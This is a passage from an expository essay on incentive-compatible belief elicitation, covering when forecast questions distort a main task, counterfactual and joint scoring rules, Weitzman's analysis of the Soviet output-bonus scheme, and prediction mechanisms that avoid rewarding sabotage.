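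Their theorem for product problems requires at least three separate tasks. Each task must either have two options or have a complete graph, and in a complete graph the payoff differences between one option and any two others must be linearly independent. The belief question must also depend on the answers to at least three tasks in some way that goes beyond a change of units. Under these conditions, a question is incentivizable exactly when it has the form

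X(a;θ) = κ(a) + v(a)[d(θ) + τ₁u₁ + τ₂u₂ + … + τₙuₙ],

where v(a) is never zero, uᵢ is the payoff from task i, and τᵢ is a fixed weight for that task. If all the weights are equal and not zero, this is ordinary alignment. The theorem also allows weights that differ, including negative ones.

The expected total score passes the test because each correct answer has the same weight. If some questions pay $1 and others $2, the expected number of correct answers also passes, with the $1 questions getting twice the weight of the $2 questions. A researcher can ask about the score on the first half alone by giving second-half questions zero weight.

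### Passing a threshold

"How likely is it that you scored at least ten out of twenty?" doesn't have this form, and it can't be asked without distortion. The BDM mechanism pays more when the person is more likely to pass. Although doing well on the test seems to be the way to pass, the answers that give the highest average score don't always give the best chance of reaching a particular score.

Pęski and Stewart illustrate this with a deliberately unrealistic test in which the same question appears four times, with four possible answers. Suppose a participant thinks answers A, B, C and D have a 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent chance of being correct. Each correct answer earns $1. The researcher also asks how likely the participant is to get at least one answer right, and offers a $5 prize through the BDM mechanism. A coin toss decides whether the participant is paid for the test or the forecast.

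| Answer sheet | Expected score | Chance of at least one correct | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 1.6 | 40% | $2.25 |
| A, A, A, B | 1.5 | 70% | $2.61 |
| A, A, B, C | 1.3 | 90% | $2.91 |
| A, B, C, D | 1.0 | 100% | $3.00 |

If only the test counts, the participant should answer A every time. With the forecast payment, the participant does better by giving four different answers, which guarantee exactly one point. A smaller forecast prize would remove this participant's incentive to vary the answers, but not everyone's. If A and B each had a 40 percent chance, changing one A to B would leave the expected test score unchanged and double the chance of getting at least one answer right, so even the smallest forecast prize would affect the choice.

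A high threshold can encourage gambling instead. Suppose a student must mark three statements true or false, knows that exactly one is false, and has no idea which. Marking all three true always gets two right. Marking one false gets all three right with a probability of one third and only one right otherwise, for an average of about 1.67. A payment that rises with the chance of a perfect score favours the gamble. The gamble becomes worthwhile when the forecast prize is above $6, given $1 per correct answer, the BDM mechanism and a fair coin.

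The general proof compares two answer keys that differ only on, say, question 5 of a 20-question test with a pass mark of 10:

1. A sheet that matches the first key perfectly scores 20 under that key and 19 under the second. It passes under both, so the bracket in the formula must be the same for both keys. The second key removes the contribution of question 5, so d must be higher under the second key by τ₅.
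2. A sheet that matches the second key perfectly also passes under both keys. By the same reasoning, d must be higher under the first key by τ₅.
3. Both can be true only if τ₅ is zero and d is the same under both keys.
4. Now take a sheet that scores exactly 10 under the first key, including a point for question 5. Under the second key it scores 9 and fails, although nothing in the formula has changed. The question therefore can't have the required form.

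### Beating the median

Confidence researchers often ask whether people think they did better than half of the group. In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), Möbius, Niederle and colleagues had participants take a paid IQ test and report how likely their score was to be above the median. They found that when people revise beliefs about their own ability, they give good news more weight than bad news and revise too little overall.

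The median depends on how other people do, but someone who is certain that it will be 12 is in the same position as someone with a fixed threshold. A payment rule that worked for every belief about the median would also have to work for a fixed threshold, so the question fails. Asking for an expected rank fails for a similar reason, since someone might be certain that everyone else will score 12.

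Pęski and Stewart note that Möbius and colleagues intended their payment to preserve the incentives in the test. No design can do this for every belief, but the practical risk depends on the payment rule. Under the BDM mechanism, people never gain by failing on purpose, so their only temptation is to choose answers that raise their chance of beating the median but lower their average score. Benoît, Dubra and Moore used that mechanism for a similar question. Zimmermann used the quadratic rule, which can also reward people for predicting that they will fail and then failing on purpose.

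Distorted test answers are a smaller concern for a study of how beliefs respond to feedback than for one that uses the test scores to measure ability. A participant who changes an answer can still honestly report the new chance of beating the median.

### Improvement between two halves

The question "How much better did you do in the second half than in the first?" passes the test because it has the required form, with positive weights for the second half and negative weights for the first. It passes even though it looks more dangerous than the threshold question, since people can make their improvement larger by failing the first half.

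Ties are again the reason. If someone thinks two answers to a question are equally likely to be right, switching between them doesn't change the expected improvement. Changing it requires giving up expected points on the test, which is unprofitable if the payment for those points is large enough. On the threshold test, switching between tied answers can change the chance of passing without reducing expected points, so raising the test payments can't solve the problem.

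Suppose the two halves are equally long. The researcher rescales the improvement to lie between 0 and 1, with one half meaning no change, and uses the BDM mechanism. The choice of answers is safe if the payment for a perfect score, times the chance that the test counts, is at least the forecast prize times the chance that the forecast counts.

For example, suppose a 20-question test pays 50 cents per correct answer, and a fair coin decides whether the participant is paid for the test or the forecast. A perfect score earns $10, so the forecast prize can be as high as $10 without distorting the answers. Suppose the researcher instead offers $20, and a participant expects to get seven out of ten in each half. Answering normally and forecasting no improvement is worth $9.75 on average, while deliberately getting the first half wrong and forecasting an improvement of seven is worth $10.36.

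Pęski and Stewart apply this to the test that Möbius and colleagues used, which had visual and verbal parts. A researcher could pay people to say how much better they did on one part than the other without distorting their test answers, but couldn't pay them to estimate their chance of scoring above half marks without doing so.

### Verdicts on common questions

A pass in this table means that at least one payment rule works, and for most of these questions that rule is a version of the BDM mechanism. A poorly chosen rule can still distort the decision.

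| Belief question | Main task | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do you expect to earn? | Any task in the model | Passes | It is the payoff itself |
| How much less will you earn than the best choice would have? | Any task in the model | Passes | It is aligned with the payoff |
| How likely is your partner to choose A? | A game with simultaneous moves | Passes | It doesn't depend on the participant's choice |
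| How likely is your answer to be right? | A quiz with a prize only for correct answers | Passes | It is the payoff divided by the prize |
| How likely is your guess to be exactly right? | A guessing game that also pays for near misses | Fails | It ignores the payment for near misses |
| How likely is your estimate to be within x of the truth? | An estimate paid by squared error | Fails | It fails on neighbouring estimates |
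| How likely is your estimate to be within x of the truth? | An estimate that earns a fixed bonus within x | Passes | It is the payoff divided by the bonus |
| What score do you expect? | A test that pays for each correct answer | Passes | Every correct answer has the same weight |
| How much did you improve between the halves? | A test that pays for each correct answer | Passes if the test pays enough | The halves have opposite weights |
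| How likely are you to have scored at least z? | A test that pays for each correct answer | Fails | Average score and chance of passing can conflict |
| How likely are you to have beaten the median? | A test that pays for each correct answer | Fails | It is a threshold question for anyone sure of the median |

Whether a question can be asked without distortion depends on both the question and the main task. Suppose a test pays $10 for scoring at least ten and nothing otherwise. "How likely are you to have passed?" can then be asked without distortion because it is about the payoff. But the payment rule gives participants a reason to maximise their chance of passing even before anyone asks for a forecast, so their answers on the test may no longer be the ones they think most likely to be right.

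### How serious a failure is

A question fails even if a payment rule would distort the choice only for people with unusual beliefs, so a failure doesn't mean that most participants have a reason to cheat. In the repaired BDM example, someone with an unusual belief could gain about a cent by cheating. In the example with estimates of 50 and 62, the gain was more than a dollar.

The threshold question causes trouble only if people think that the answers to different questions are related. If they treat the questions as unrelated, a better chance of being right on any one of them also gives a better chance of passing, and the BDM mechanism causes no distortion. That assumption is reasonable for a general-knowledge quiz on scattered topics, but much less safe for ten questions about the same passage, where one misunderstanding could make several answers wrong.

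Participants also have to notice the opportunity, and the hedging experiments suggest that many won't unless it is obvious. Whether or not they do, the researcher can no longer truthfully tell them that they should treat the main task as if it stood alone.

### Where the test doesn't apply

Outside the laboratory, a researcher often doesn't know every payoff or never learns which state occurred. With less information, the researcher has fewer payment rules to choose from, so a question that fails in Pęski and Stewart's model will still fail, and one that passes may fail too. If students find a test tiring, for instance, the effort makes their real payoff lower than their earnings, and the expected score isn't aligned with that payoff.

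The theorems also cover only questions about expected values, which include probabilities. They don't cover questions about the rank a person thinks is most likely, or about their median score, the one they think they are equally likely to land above or below. Pęski and Stewart expect that looking at ties will help with these questions too, but they have no general result.

The lemma is of little use when there are only two or three states. With three states, two numbers describe a person's whole belief. Requiring a tie between two choices fixes one of them, and requiring a particular honest answer usually fixes the other, leaving no second belief to compare. Some questions still can't be asked without distortion if the payment can depend only on the report and the question's outcome. Pęski and Stewart don't know whether any such questions remain when the payment can also depend directly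 on the state. This gap matters little in practice, because a researcher can learn the whole belief by asking for one probability if there are two states, or two if there are three.

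## Asking several questions when one is not enough

When a question isn't aligned, a researcher can often work out its answer from the answers to other questions that are safe to pay for. In the number game, no payment rule is safe for the question "How likely is your guess to be exactly right?" But the researcher can ask every participant how likely the number is to be 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then look up the probability they gave for the number they guessed.

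### Asking for the whole belief

These four probabilities make up the participant's whole belief about the state. To pay for them, let r₁ to r₄ be the reported probabilities, and let x₁ to x₄ be 1 for the number that turns out to be right and 0 for the others. The participant wins the prize with probability

1 − ½[(x₁ − r₁)² + (x₂ − r₂)² + (x₃ − r₃)² + (x₄ − r₄)²].

Someone who believes 0.40, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25, and says so, has a 65.75 percent chance of the prize. That chance is the same after every guess because the questions are the same. With a $10 prize and a coin toss between game and forecast, the forecast adds about $3.29 to the value of each guess, and guess 3 remains the best. (Anyone who takes the general formula from *How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?* should know that it appears there without its minus sign, and so rewards the worst reports.)

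Another way to pay for a whole belief is a method that de Haan (2020) calls Random Partitions. The payment also depends on a random division of the states into groups, and reports closer to the true belief give a higher chance of winning the prize.

Asking for a person's whole belief can take too many questions. A quiz question with four options needs only three probabilities, since the fourth follows from them. But a whole belief about a test with 20 such questions covers more than a trillion possible answer keys. Pęski and Stewart consider it impractical to ask for whole beliefs when there are more than a small number of states. They point out that asking directly for the one number the researcher wants could save time and make the reports less noisy.

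### Scoring every choice

Chen, Wang and Zhang propose a list of questions whose length depends on the number of choices instead of the number of states. Their counterfactual scoring rule asks and scores the same question for every choice the person could have made:

1. The participant makes a choice in the main task.
2. For every available choice, including the ones they rejected, the participant reports what they would expect the quantity Y to be if they had made that choice.
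3. The researcher works out what Y would have been after each choice, adds up the squared errors of all the reports, and subtracts the total from the main-task payoff. The participant wins a fixed prize with a probability that rises in proportion to the result.

If the person chose a and reported rⱼ for each possible choice aⱼ, the result in step 3 is

u(a;θ) − Σⱼ[Y(aⱼ;θ) − rⱼ]².

Its expected value is

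E[u(a;θ)] − Σⱼ Var Y(aⱼ;θ) − Σⱼ(rⱼ − E[Y(aⱼ;θ)])².

The last term is zero when every report is honest. The middle term adds up the variances for all the choices, so the person can't reduce it by choosing something predictable. They could under an ordinary quadratic rule, which deducts only the variance for the choice they made. Only the first term, the expected payoff in the main task, depends on a.

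Suppose option A pays $6 for certain, and option B pays either $20 or nothing, which the participant considers equally likely. The researcher asks, "How likely are you to get at least $5?" and offers a $20 prize for the forecast through the BDM mechanism. A coin toss decides whether the option or the forecast counts. The honest answer is 100 percent after choosing A and 50 percent after choosing B.

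| Option | Expected payoff in the main task | Forecast reward with one BDM question | Overall value | Forecast reward with both options scored | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $20.00 | $13.00 | $17.50 | $11.75 |
| B | $10 | $12.50 | $11.25 | $17.50 | $13.75 |

With one BDM question, A becomes the better choice although it pays $4 less on average in the main task. In the last two columns, the researcher asks how likely the participant would be to get at least $5 with each option, and offers the same $20 prize for the average of the two quadratic scores. An honest participant expects a perfect score for A and 0.75 for B, so their expected payment for the two answers is $17.50 whichever option they took. B is then better by $2 on average, because it pays $4 more in the main task and the main task has a one-half chance of counting.

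The researcher has to score both answers. If the participant answers both questions but the quadratic score covers only the option they chose, A is worth $13.00 and B is worth $12.50, which brings back the distortion.

An ordinary BDM payment distorts the choice in this example, but the researcher doesn't need a second question to fix it. With only these two options, the question is aligned, so the researcher can adjust the payment as in the horse race. Since $6 is 30 percent of $20, the researcher can treat A as a ticket with a 30 percent chance of the forecast prize. An honest answer after A then earns $10.90 instead of $20, so A is worth $8.45 overall and B is the better choice again.

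That repair works only if the researcher knows what each option is worth to the participant. The counterfactual scoring rule doesn't need this information because its score is the same whatever the participant chose. Chen, Wang and Zhang prove that the rule works for any question and any main task in their model.

### Games in which the other player responds

The ultimatum game shows why it helps not to need to know the participant's payoffs. The question "How likely is your offer to be accepted?" depends on the offer. If proposers cared only about their own money, the question would be aligned for any offer that leaves them something, because dividing their payoff by the amount they would keep gives 1 if the offer is accepted and 0 if it is refused. But researchers often run ultimatum games to find out how much proposers care about fairness, so they can't assume they already know this.

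Some experimenters asked about every possible offer long before anyone proposed the counterfactual scoring rule. *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008) used an internet panel that represented the Dutch population. Proposers could divide €10 in eight ways, from keeping everything to giving everything away. The researchers left out the equal split so that everyone had to offer more or less than half. The analysis covers 377 proposers, who made an offer and then estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each of the eight possible offers. Some instead estimated how many would reject each offer, which let the researchers account for the effect of wording.

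Responders also decided in advance whether they would accept each of the eight offers, a procedure called the strategy method. The researchers therefore knew what each responder would have done with offers that nobody made, and could have scored all eight answers. They chose not to pay for the answers, citing two earlier studies in which payment made no significant difference to stated beliefs. They asked the questions only after the offer so that the questions couldn't influence it.

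The proposers' average beliefs differed substantially from the actual acceptance rates. A model of preferences that used these stated beliefs predicted behaviour much better than one that assumed proposers knew the actual rates.

Pęski and Stewart name two other experiments with sequential moves that asked about the responses to all possible actions, and note that asking about all of them removes any possibility of distortion. *Belief elicitation* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) compared unpaid questions with five paid methods in a simple two-player game. Paid answers predicted participants' own behaviour better than unpaid answers did, but were no more accurate.

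*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) reports the other experiment, which studied rules that impose large fines for lying and for improper use of arbitration. The fines led people to retaliate against those who used arbitration legitimately. In a setting like this, people's beliefs about the moves they avoid can matter as much as their beliefs about the moves they make. Someone who expects retaliation may never call for arbitration, and asking only about the move they made would not reveal why.

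### What the extra questions cost

To score a forecast about a rejected option, the researcher has to know how that option would have turned out. This is easy for lotteries and for investments with public returns. In games, the researcher usually has to use the strategy method, which may affect how people respond. Bellemare and colleagues cite two studies that found no significant difference between decisions made in advance and decisions made after seeing the actual offer. They also cite two that did find differences, in simpler ultimatum games and in bargaining with costly punishment.

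Sometimes nobody can find out what would have happened under the option a person didn't choose. Chen, Wang and Zhang illustrate their rule with Niederle and Vesterlund's experiment, in which people chose between a fixed rate per correct answer and a tournament. Under the rule, each participant would be asked how likely they are to earn at least some amount under each scheme. This works for the final choice, in which people chose how to be paid for a score they already had. It works less well for the earlier choice, which people made before doing the sums. Someone who picked the tournament might have worked harder or more nervously than they would have for a fixed rate, so nobody knows what they would have scored under the fixed rate.

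Each extra question also weakens the incentive to answer the others carefully. With a $20 prize, a coin toss and one quadratic question, a report that is ten percentage points off costs the forecaster 10 cents on average. If the same prize has to cover eight questions, the same error in one of them costs 1.25 cents on average.

Answering several questions also takes mental effort, because participants must imagine having made choices they rejected, perhaps for reasons they never put into numbers. Chen, Wang and Zhang argue that this is a modest demand in the tournament example, since the person judges only one uncertainty, their rank, under one additional scenario. That seems right for two payment schemes, but it is hard to believe for a hundred possible estimates. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiment on how well people answer such questions.

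One compromise is to divide the choices into groups and ask one question per group. The payment can still favour one choice over another within a group, so this makes sense only if the researcher has good reason to think it won't.

### Reducing the list

Often the answers for different choices are so closely related that a few questions determine all of them. Suppose a participant guesses a whole number, wins a prize only for an exact hit, and thinks the number is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 30, 60 and 10 percent. The researcher wants to know the expected squared error of the guess. This example is from Chen, Wang and Zhang, with the scale changed. The best guess is 2, with an expected squared error of 0.4, but a BDM payment on the squared error itself favours guessing 3, for which the expected squared error is 1.8.

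For a guess a and a true number θ, the squared error is

(a − θ)² = a² − 2aθ + θ².

So the researcher needs only the average of θ and the average of θ², which are 1.8 and 3.6 for this person. For a guess of 2, the formula gives 4 − 7.2 + 3.6 = 0.4. Neither question depends on the guess, so any proper scoring rule is safe. Two questions are enough even if the number can be anything from 1 to 100, whereas the counterfactual scoring rule would need a hundred questions.

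To find how many questions are enough in general, the researcher can write Y as a table with a row for each choice and a column for each state. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows from which all the others follow by scaling and adding, and one question for each of those rows is enough. The squared-error table has rank 3 because its rows are built from θ, θ² and a constant. The constant doesn't need a question, so questions about θ and θ² are enough.

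The same method can rescue a threshold question on a very short test. Suppose a student marks three statements true or false, and the researcher wants the probability that at least two of the marks are right. There are eight ways to fill in the sheet, and the whole belief takes seven probabilities. The table has rank 5, again including a constant, so four questions will do: how likely each statement is to be true, and how likely it is that an odd number of them are true. For a student who marks all three true, the chance of getting at least two right is

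½(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − s),

where the p's are the answers about the single statements and s is the answer about the odd number. A student who knows that exactly one statement is false, but not which, gives each a two-thirds chance and puts s at zero. The formula gives 1, as it should.

Few people have ever thought about the average of a squared number, or about whether an odd number of statements is true, so their answers to these shorter lists may be worse than eight answers to a more natural question. Even with the savings, a threshold question about a 20-question test with four options each would still require more answers than anyone would give.

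### Joint alignment

The questions so far didn't depend on the participant's choice, but a researcher can also keep the original question about that choice and add others so that paying for the answers doesn't change the choice. Pęski and Stewart show that a researcher can always combine two questions that are each aligned with the main task. Chen, Wang and Zhang found a weaker condition, joint alignment, under which questions that can't be used separately can be used together.

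Suppose participants in a laboratory game choose which crop to plant and earn the crop's simulated revenue. The researcher asks how much profit they expect after paying for fuel. An ordinary BDM payment for this answer would give them a reason to choose crops that need little fuel, although the game rewards only revenue. So the researcher also asks what fuel price they expect. If the chosen crop needs 10 litres, adding ten times the reported price to the reported profit gives a forecast of revenue. The researcher can use the BDM mechanism to pay for that forecast without distorting the choice of crop, and any proper scoring rule to pay for the fuel price forecast. To maximise both payments, participants have to report both expectations honestly.

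In general, let X(a;θ) be a column of m questions. They are jointly aligned if

X(a;θ) = Γ(a)[λu(a;θ) + d(θ)] + κ(a).

Here λ is a column of fixed numbers, d(θ) is a column of quantities that depend only on the state, and κ(a) is a column of constants for each choice. Γ(a) is a square table of weights that must be invertible, so a researcher who knows the choice can separate the m answers. In the crop game, Γ(a) combines revenue and the fuel price into profit. If Γ(a) never mixes the questions, each question is aligned separately.

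The squared-error question can also work this way if it is paired with a question about the average of θ². After a guess a, the researcher subtracts a² and the second answer from the first, then divides by −2a to get the average of θ. This fails when a is 0, because the two questions are then identical and the weights can't be inverted. The original version of the example includes 0 as a possible guess, but numbering the guesses from 1 avoids the problem.

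*The Counterfactual Scoring Rule* (June 2026), a newer version of the theory by Chen, Wang and Zhang, uses the main-task payoff to shorten the list of questions. It splits the wanted question into a part that the payoff accounts for and a residual that supplemental questions have to recover. The rank of the residual is the minimum number of questions required, which Chen, Wang and Zhang call a tight question budget. In the crop game, profit differs from revenue by the cost of fuel, so a single supplemental question about the fuel price is enough, however many crops there are.

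### When no other set of questions will do

Joint alignment is enough to make a set of questions incentivizable. Chen, Wang and Zhang show that it is also necessary under a stronger condition, which they call robust incentivizability. This condition allows for a participant misreading a question in a way that shifts its value by some amount in each state. A set of questions is robustly incentivizable if, whatever the shifts, the researcher can adjust the questions to match and still pay for honest answers without distorting the choice.

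Their main theorem says that a set of m questions is robustly incentivizable exactly when it is jointly aligned, under three conditions on the graph of adjacent choices:

- Removing any single choice leaves the rest of the graph connected.
- The graph's loops are short. There must be a shortest possible set of loops from which all the others can be built, in which every loop has fewer than n − m + 1 steps, where n is the number of states.
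- Around each of those loops, the payoff differences are as independent as they can be. They always add up to zero, and there must be no other relation between them.

The proof resembles Kirchhoff's voltage law, by which the voltage drops around any loop in a circuit add to zero. Each pair of adjacent choices has an exchange rate between the answers after one and those after the other. If the rates around every loop multiply to one, the researcher can assign consistent weights Γ(a) to all the choices, as a physicist can assign a voltage to every point in the circuit.

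Pęski and Stewart's theorem for a single question required every pair of choices to be adjacent. This one allows many non-adjacent pairs, and a related result covers tests with only two tasks, which they had left open. The tradeoff is the stronger requirement. A set of questions that isn't jointly aligned fails the robust test, but some payment rule might still work for people who understand the questions exactly as the researcher meant them.

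If removing one choice splits the graph, the alignment formula can differ between the pieces. Suppose four answers come in two pairs. The right answer pays $10, the other member of its pair pays $6, and skipping always pays $6. Answers from different pairs are never both best, because anyone who found them equally good would rather skip. The graph then consists of two triangles that meet at the skip option, and the researcher can use a different formula for each.

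In an ordinary quiz question with a single prize, every pair of answers is adjacent and the basic loops are triangles. With n options, the theorem then covers up to n − 3 questions, so with ten options it applies to any set of seven or fewer. With four options, it covers only a single question, three well-chosen questions reveal the whole belief, and the case of two is open.

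## Forecasts of results the forecaster can influence

The theory so far assumes that people can't change which answers are correct, but outside the laboratory many forecasters can. Pęski and Stewart mention a builder who asks a contractor how likely a project is to finish by a given date, and shareholders who ask a chief executive what profit to expect from a new strategy. Both the contractor and the chief executive can still change the result after answering, and paying them for accuracy may affect how they change it.

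### Failing a test on purpose

The usual example is a student who forecasts whether they will pass a test. According to Pęski and Stewart, *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (Chambers and Lambert, 2021) discusses the possibility that the student might fail on purpose to earn more from the forecast.

Suppose a researcher asks a student before the test for the probability of passing, and pays up to $20 for the forecast under the quadratic rule. A student who reports a probability r earns 20(2r − 1) dollars more by passing than by failing. This amount is negative when r is below one half, so a student who honestly reports 40 percent earns $4 more by failing. In the quiz, people gave a wrong answer and then forecast that it was wrong. Here the forecast comes first, so even a student who did not plan to cheat can have a reason to fail.

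A student who does plan ahead can report zero, hand in a blank paper and collect the full $20. If the student instead tries to pass, with a 70 percent chance of success, an honest forecast pays $15.80 on average. Trying is the better plan only if passing is worth more than $6 to the student, apart from the forecast payment.

The BDM mechanism gives students no reason to fail on purpose. A student who reports r has a chance r of ending up with the bet on passing, so passing raises their expected payment by 20r dollars. The researcher should keep the random draw secret until after the test, because if a student learns beforehand that they have the lottery instead of the bet, their payment no longer depends on the result.

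But the BDM mechanism can also make people work harder. Suppose passing a test is worth $8 to a student, and studying would raise their chance of passing from 50 to 80 percent but feel as bad as losing $3. Without a payment for forecasting, studying isn't worthwhile, because it adds only $2.40 to the expected value of taking the test. With a $20 BDM prize, studying also raises the expected payment for the forecast from $12.50 to $16.40, which makes it worthwhile. A school might welcome the extra studying, but a researcher who wants to know how students normally prepare has changed how they prepare.

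### Redefining the state

In this example, the state can be a list of what would happen after each choice, but it can't be whether the student passes, because the student's effort affects that. One student would pass with or without studying, another would pass only after studying, and a third would fail either way. Studying determines which entry on the list comes true but doesn't change the list. Pęski and Stewart similarly treat the other players' whole strategies as the unknown state in games where players take turns.

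The static results then apply again, and the question "How likely are you to pass?" is aligned with the student's payoff once the researcher corrects for the cost of studying. In the example, payoffs range from −$3 (studying and failing) to $8 (passing without studying), a spread of $11. If the student studied, the researcher should offer a ticket that wins the forecast prize with probability 8/11 after a pass and never after a fail. If the student didn't study, the ticket should always win after a pass and win with probability 3/11 after a fail. An honest forecast is then worth about $13.39 if the student studies and $14.05 if they don't, so the student keeps their original plan.

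To do this, the researcher has to see whether the student studied and know how much they disliked it. That is plausible if the burden of studying is a fee, but very implausible if it is boredom. When the researcher can't see the effort, they can ask what the opportunity is worth to the person, as in the example of the farmer and the new seed.

Redefining the state also works for a series of choices if the person learns nothing along the way, because a complete plan can then count as a single choice. If they do learn something, a forecast they make halfway through depends on what they have learned, which their earlier choices may have affected.

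### The Soviet bonus scheme

Soviet planners faced a version of this problem long before experimenters did. A factory earned a bonus for beating its output target, so its manager had an incentive to understate to planners how much it could produce. In 1971 the Soviet Union began introducing a bonus that depended on both the manager's forecast and the factory's output. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out what such a bonus encourages a manager to do.

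Let f be the forecast and y the actual output. Apart from a fixed amount, the bonus is

βf + α(y − f) if y is at least f,

βf − γ(f − y) if y is below f,

with 0 < α < β < γ. Suppose the three numbers are $1, $2 and $5. Each unit the manager promises and delivers earns $2, each unit beyond the promise earns $1, and each missing unit costs $5.

To find the best forecast, consider raising it by one unit. If output turns out to be high enough, the manager gains β − α, because the bonus treats one more unit as promised instead of unexpected. If output falls short, the manager loses γ − β. At the best forecast, these balance:

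(β − α) × P(y ≥ f) = (γ − β) × P(y < f).

Since the two probabilities add up to 1,

P(y < f) = (β − α)/(γ − α).

With $1, $2 and $5, this is 1/4, so the manager should name the 25th percentile, the level that output has a 75 percent chance of reaching. The Soviet rules required α to be at least 30 percent below β and γ at least 30 percent above it. When both differ from β by exactly 30 percent, the best forecast is the median.

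The table shows the bonus for a manager who thinks that every output between 80 and 120 is equally likely.

| Forecast | Output 80 | Output 90 | Output 100 | Output 120 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $160 | $170 | $180 | $200 | $180 |
| 90 | $130 | $180 | $190 | $210 | $185 |
| 100 | $100 | $150 | $200 | $220 | $180 |

The forecast of 90 is the 25th percentile and has the highest average. The values in every row rise from left to right, so producing more pays more whatever the manager has forecast. Each extra unit is worth $5 below the forecast and $1 above it.

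### Why a bonus for closeness is different

Suppose the firm instead pays $200, less $2 for every unit by which output misses the forecast in either direction. A manager who doesn't adjust output to fit the forecast should forecast the median. But if the manager forecasts 100 and the factory is on course to make 110, finishing the last ten units reduces the manager's pay by $20, so the manager does better by stopping production at 100. Better still, the manager could forecast zero and produce nothing, which earns the full $200.

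Weitzman's scheme also penalizes inaccuracy. With the same three numbers, the bonus is $2 for every unit produced, minus $1 for each unit above the forecast or $3 for each unit below it. In the table, a forecast of 90 and an output of 100 give $200 − $10 = $190. The penalty alone would reward stopping at the forecast, but each extra unit earns $2 and loses only $1, so producing more still increases the bonus. Clark and Friesen guarded against stopping at the forecast in the same way in their experiment.

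### Effort and later targets

Weitzman's basic result assumes that output depends only on luck. He then considers a manager who can raise output through extra effort. Suppose the effort for each extra unit is as unpleasant to the manager as losing $3. Making up a shortfall is worthwhile, because a missing unit costs $5, but exceeding the forecast isn't. The manager therefore makes up every shortfall, and output never falls below the forecast. Because each unit of shortfall is now as bad as losing $3 instead of $5, the best forecast rises to the (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) quantile, which is the median of what the factory would produce without the extra effort.

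Planners would welcome this, since they need to know how much steel is coming more than they need an unbiased opinion about it. It is less welcome to someone studying managers' beliefs, because the forecast has changed the output. A researcher who doesn't know how much the manager dislikes extra effort can't tell whether a forecast of 100 is the manager's median or 25th percentile. Managers who dislike risk also choose lower forecasts, which adds to the uncertainty.

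Weitzman recommends setting β in proportion to the value of a promised unit, α to the value of an unexpected one, and γ to the damage from an unexpected one-unit shortfall. He found no sign that Soviet planners had thought seriously about how to set these numbers. He also suggests using the scheme for government contracts, with cost savings in place of output, to give a firm a reason to reveal its best estimate of a project's cost at the start.

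The main objection is that planners may use this year's output to set next year's target. In the Soviet version, planners first set a tentative target. The manager then gained β, here $2, for each unit by which the forecast exceeded that target, and lost β for each unit by which it fell short. If next year's tentative target rises by one unit and the basic bonus stays the same, the manager's bonus falls by $2. A unit of output above the forecast earns only $1 this year, so a manager who thinks it will raise next year's target by a full unit has an incentive to hold it back.

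Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman acknowledged that the reform hadn't eliminated it, but expected it to be milder because planners were supposed to fix the numbers for five years at a time. He also noted that the authorities had changed bonus schemes midway in the past. Grigoriadis writes in lecture slides that the scheme didn't work in practice because planners raised targets the following year. The formula can't solve this problem because it assumes that planners won't later use the forecast or the output against the manager.

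### Selling the forecaster a share

Osband and Reichelstein (1985), in *Information-eliciting compensation schemes*, took up the design of payments that draw out what people know. Weitzman's bonus elicits a quantile, but a similar one can elicit the expected output. For output between 0 and 200, a firm could pay

fy/100 − f²/200 dollars.

This amounts to selling the manager a share of the output. A manager who forecasts 60 units pays $18 and receives 60 cents for every unit produced. One who forecasts 100 pays $50 and receives a dollar per unit. A manager who expects to produce 100 units makes $42 on average from the first deal and $50 from the second. Forecasting 120 would earn that manager only $48 on average, because the extra share costs more than it is worth.

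The best forecast is always the expected output m, and an honest manager expects to earn m²/200. Apart from a constant, the payment is a rescaled BDM reward. The price makes an honest forecast the most profitable in expectation, and the share gives the manager a reason to want high output. But the share is small when the forecast is low, and a manager who forecasts zero has no stake in the output.

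### Forecasters who could cause harm

Companies sometimes ask many employees to predict whether a product will launch successfully. They can do this with a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Someone who has bet against the launch can profit by sabotaging it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied payment rules that never reward such behaviour. They call these rules principal-aligned, where the principal is the person or firm that asks for the forecast.

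For a yes-or-no event that the firm wants to happen, the condition is that the forecaster must earn at least as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, whatever they report. The BDM mechanism satisfies this condition but the quadratic rule doesn't, as the student's forecast showed. Shi and colleagues describe all the principal-aligned proper scoring rules, and extend the analysis to cases where the firm's interests are uncertain or where forecasters can take only certain actions.

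Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism with n forecasters can cost on the order of n times as much as one that isn't principal-aligned. In an ordinary market where people revise a shared estimate one after another, each person earns the score of the new estimate minus the score of the old one. The intermediate scores cancel when these payments are added up, so the firm pays only for the improvement from the first estimate to the last, however many people take part.

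A safe scoring rule becomes unsafe when a firm uses it to pay employees for changing a shared estimate. Suppose the shared estimate for the launch is 80 percent, the BDM prize is $1,000, and an employee lowers the estimate to 50 percent. Averaging over the BDM draw, the employee loses $105 if the launch succeeds and gains $195 if it fails, which is a reason to sabotage it. Paying every employee separately would remove that reason, but ten employees could then cost the firm up to $10,000 instead of $1,000.

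A principal-aligned rule only ensures that the forecast payment doesn't encourage harm. It can't stop an employee who wants the launch to fail because a rival team will get the budget. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) presents scoring rules that account for advisers' own interest in what the principal decides.

### Advisers whose forecast settles the decision

An expert can influence a result just by giving advice, if a firm acts on it. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a firm that asks an expert which action to take and what will happen if the firm takes it. The firm follows the recommendation, sees the outcome and pays the expert. It never finds out what the other actions would have led to.

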